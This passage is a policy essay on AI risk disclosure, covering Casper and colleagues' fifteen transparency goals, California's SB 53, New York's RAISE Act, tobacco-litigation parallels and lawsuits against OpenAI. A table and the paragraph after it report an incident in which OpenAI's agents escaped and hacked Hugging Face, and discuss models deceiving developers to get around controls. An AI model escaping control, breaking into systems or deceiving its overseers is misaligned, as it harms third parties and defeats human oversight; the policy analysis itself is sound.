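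*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports experiments with 10,800 people. Headlines about AI catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. This counts against the theory that talk of extinction distracts the public, though such talk may still distract politicians.

Baum also suggested imposing consequences on people who make false claims. He cites an experiment in which researchers sent letters to randomly chosen state legislators, warning that fact-checkers could damage their reputations. Legislators who received the letters were significantly less likely to make false statements. The method suits politicians and scholars better than anonymous accounts, which have no reputation to lose.

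### The 15 goals

Casper and colleagues would make companies create and share evidence before anyone has to sue for it. Their first goal is a government institute that studies AI risks. Nine more would require developers of the most advanced systems to put information on record:

- registration of each system with the government;
- its intended behavior and basic facts such as its size;
- the company's own risk assessments;
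- risk assessments by independent outsiders;
- plans for reducing the risks;
- reports on how people use the system after release;
- security measures;
- computing power;
- procedures for shutting the system down.

The remaining five would open these records to officials and, in redacted form, to the public; let courts compare different developers' records; label AI-generated content; protect whistleblowers; and require reports of serious incidents.

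Many of the goals concern paperwork because companies otherwise have a reason not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw can help the other side in court. Tobacco companies had learned this long before. The Minnesota lawyers found a note in which a Philip Morris research official proposed keeping documents in Germany and destroying letters sent to his home. Lawsuits that use companies' internal documents against them can lead other companies to write less down, unless the law also requires them to keep records.

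Developers might object that the records would lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded legislators. That is a good answer to anyone who has asked for more evidence, but it won't reassure a company that expects legislators to misread the evidence.

In February 2025, the United States fully met only the first goal. Of the seven jurisdictions Casper and colleagues compared, only China and the European Union protected AI whistleblowers, only the EU had enacted incident reporting, and none let courts compare developers' records.

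### What the state laws would reveal

Three American states have since passed AI safety laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects some whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

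A 15-day deadline is a great improvement on forty years. But a law requires disclosure only of what its definitions cover, and much of the conduct reported in 2026 falls outside them.

| Conduct reported in 2026 | Would the state laws have revealed it? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents escaped and hacked Hugging Face | Perhaps, through incident reports, but OpenAI disclosed it anyway |
| Build American AI paid influencers who did not name it | No, because the laws cover developers and not political groups |
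| A contractor for Leading the Future used a news site without reporters | No, for the same reason |
| Federal officials held back test results | No, though developers' own reports could fill part of the gap |

The Hugging Face case shows how much the duty to report depends on a law's wording. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical incident if it causes death or injury. It also counts cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A swarm of agents that broke into another company but hurt nobody might meet neither test, so its developer could argue that it had nothing to report.

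SB 53's whistleblower protection is also narrow. It covers employees who assess or manage the most serious risks, and it protects reports to government authorities or people inside the company, but not to the press. Such a law would not have protected Merrell Williams, both because he worked for an outside law firm and because his documents went to journalists and researchers. His 4,000 pages were a tiny fraction of what Minnesota later obtained, but they came out four years before the settlement. To encourage disclosures like his, a law would have to protect contractors and, at least when officials fail to act, leaks to the public.

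Audits could do the most to counter selective sharing of test results, but only if auditors can see every test a company ran, not just those it submits. California also bars developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but a one-sided selection of accurate results might not break that rule.

The federal government could also override the state laws. Bommasani and colleagues recall that weaker federal regulation of tobacco preempted stronger action by the states. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a one-line warning on each pack that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". South Dakota had considered requiring a skull and crossbones. Build American AI is campaigning for federal regulation of AI in place of state regulation. This could have the same result if Congress passes a weak law and forbids states to go further.

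### What lawsuits against AI companies have brought out

More than 20 lawsuits were pending against OpenAI in June 2026, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). That month Florida became the first state to sue the company. The state alleges that ChatGPT contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide, and it wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. Stan also reports that courts have refused to let chatbot makers use the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, so more of these cases may reach the stage where companies must hand over documents.

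None has yet produced an archive like Minnesota's. The best-known documents so far come from Elon Musk's suit over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a business. They include the founders' emails and a deposition in which Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, discussed a memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. The accusation bears on whether to trust the company's leaders, but it doesn't show that they privately thought a model was more dangerous than they told the public.

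The cases over suicide and violence might show this for harms to individual users. They are less likely to uncover company files about losing control of AI, because courts generally order a company to produce only what is relevant to the plaintiff's injury, and nobody can sue over a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Many suits also end before trial, as those against the chatbot company Character.AI did when it settled, and a private settlement can keep the documents sealed. Minnesota's lawyers made public access to the files a condition of settling, and Florida's attorney general could demand the same of OpenAI.
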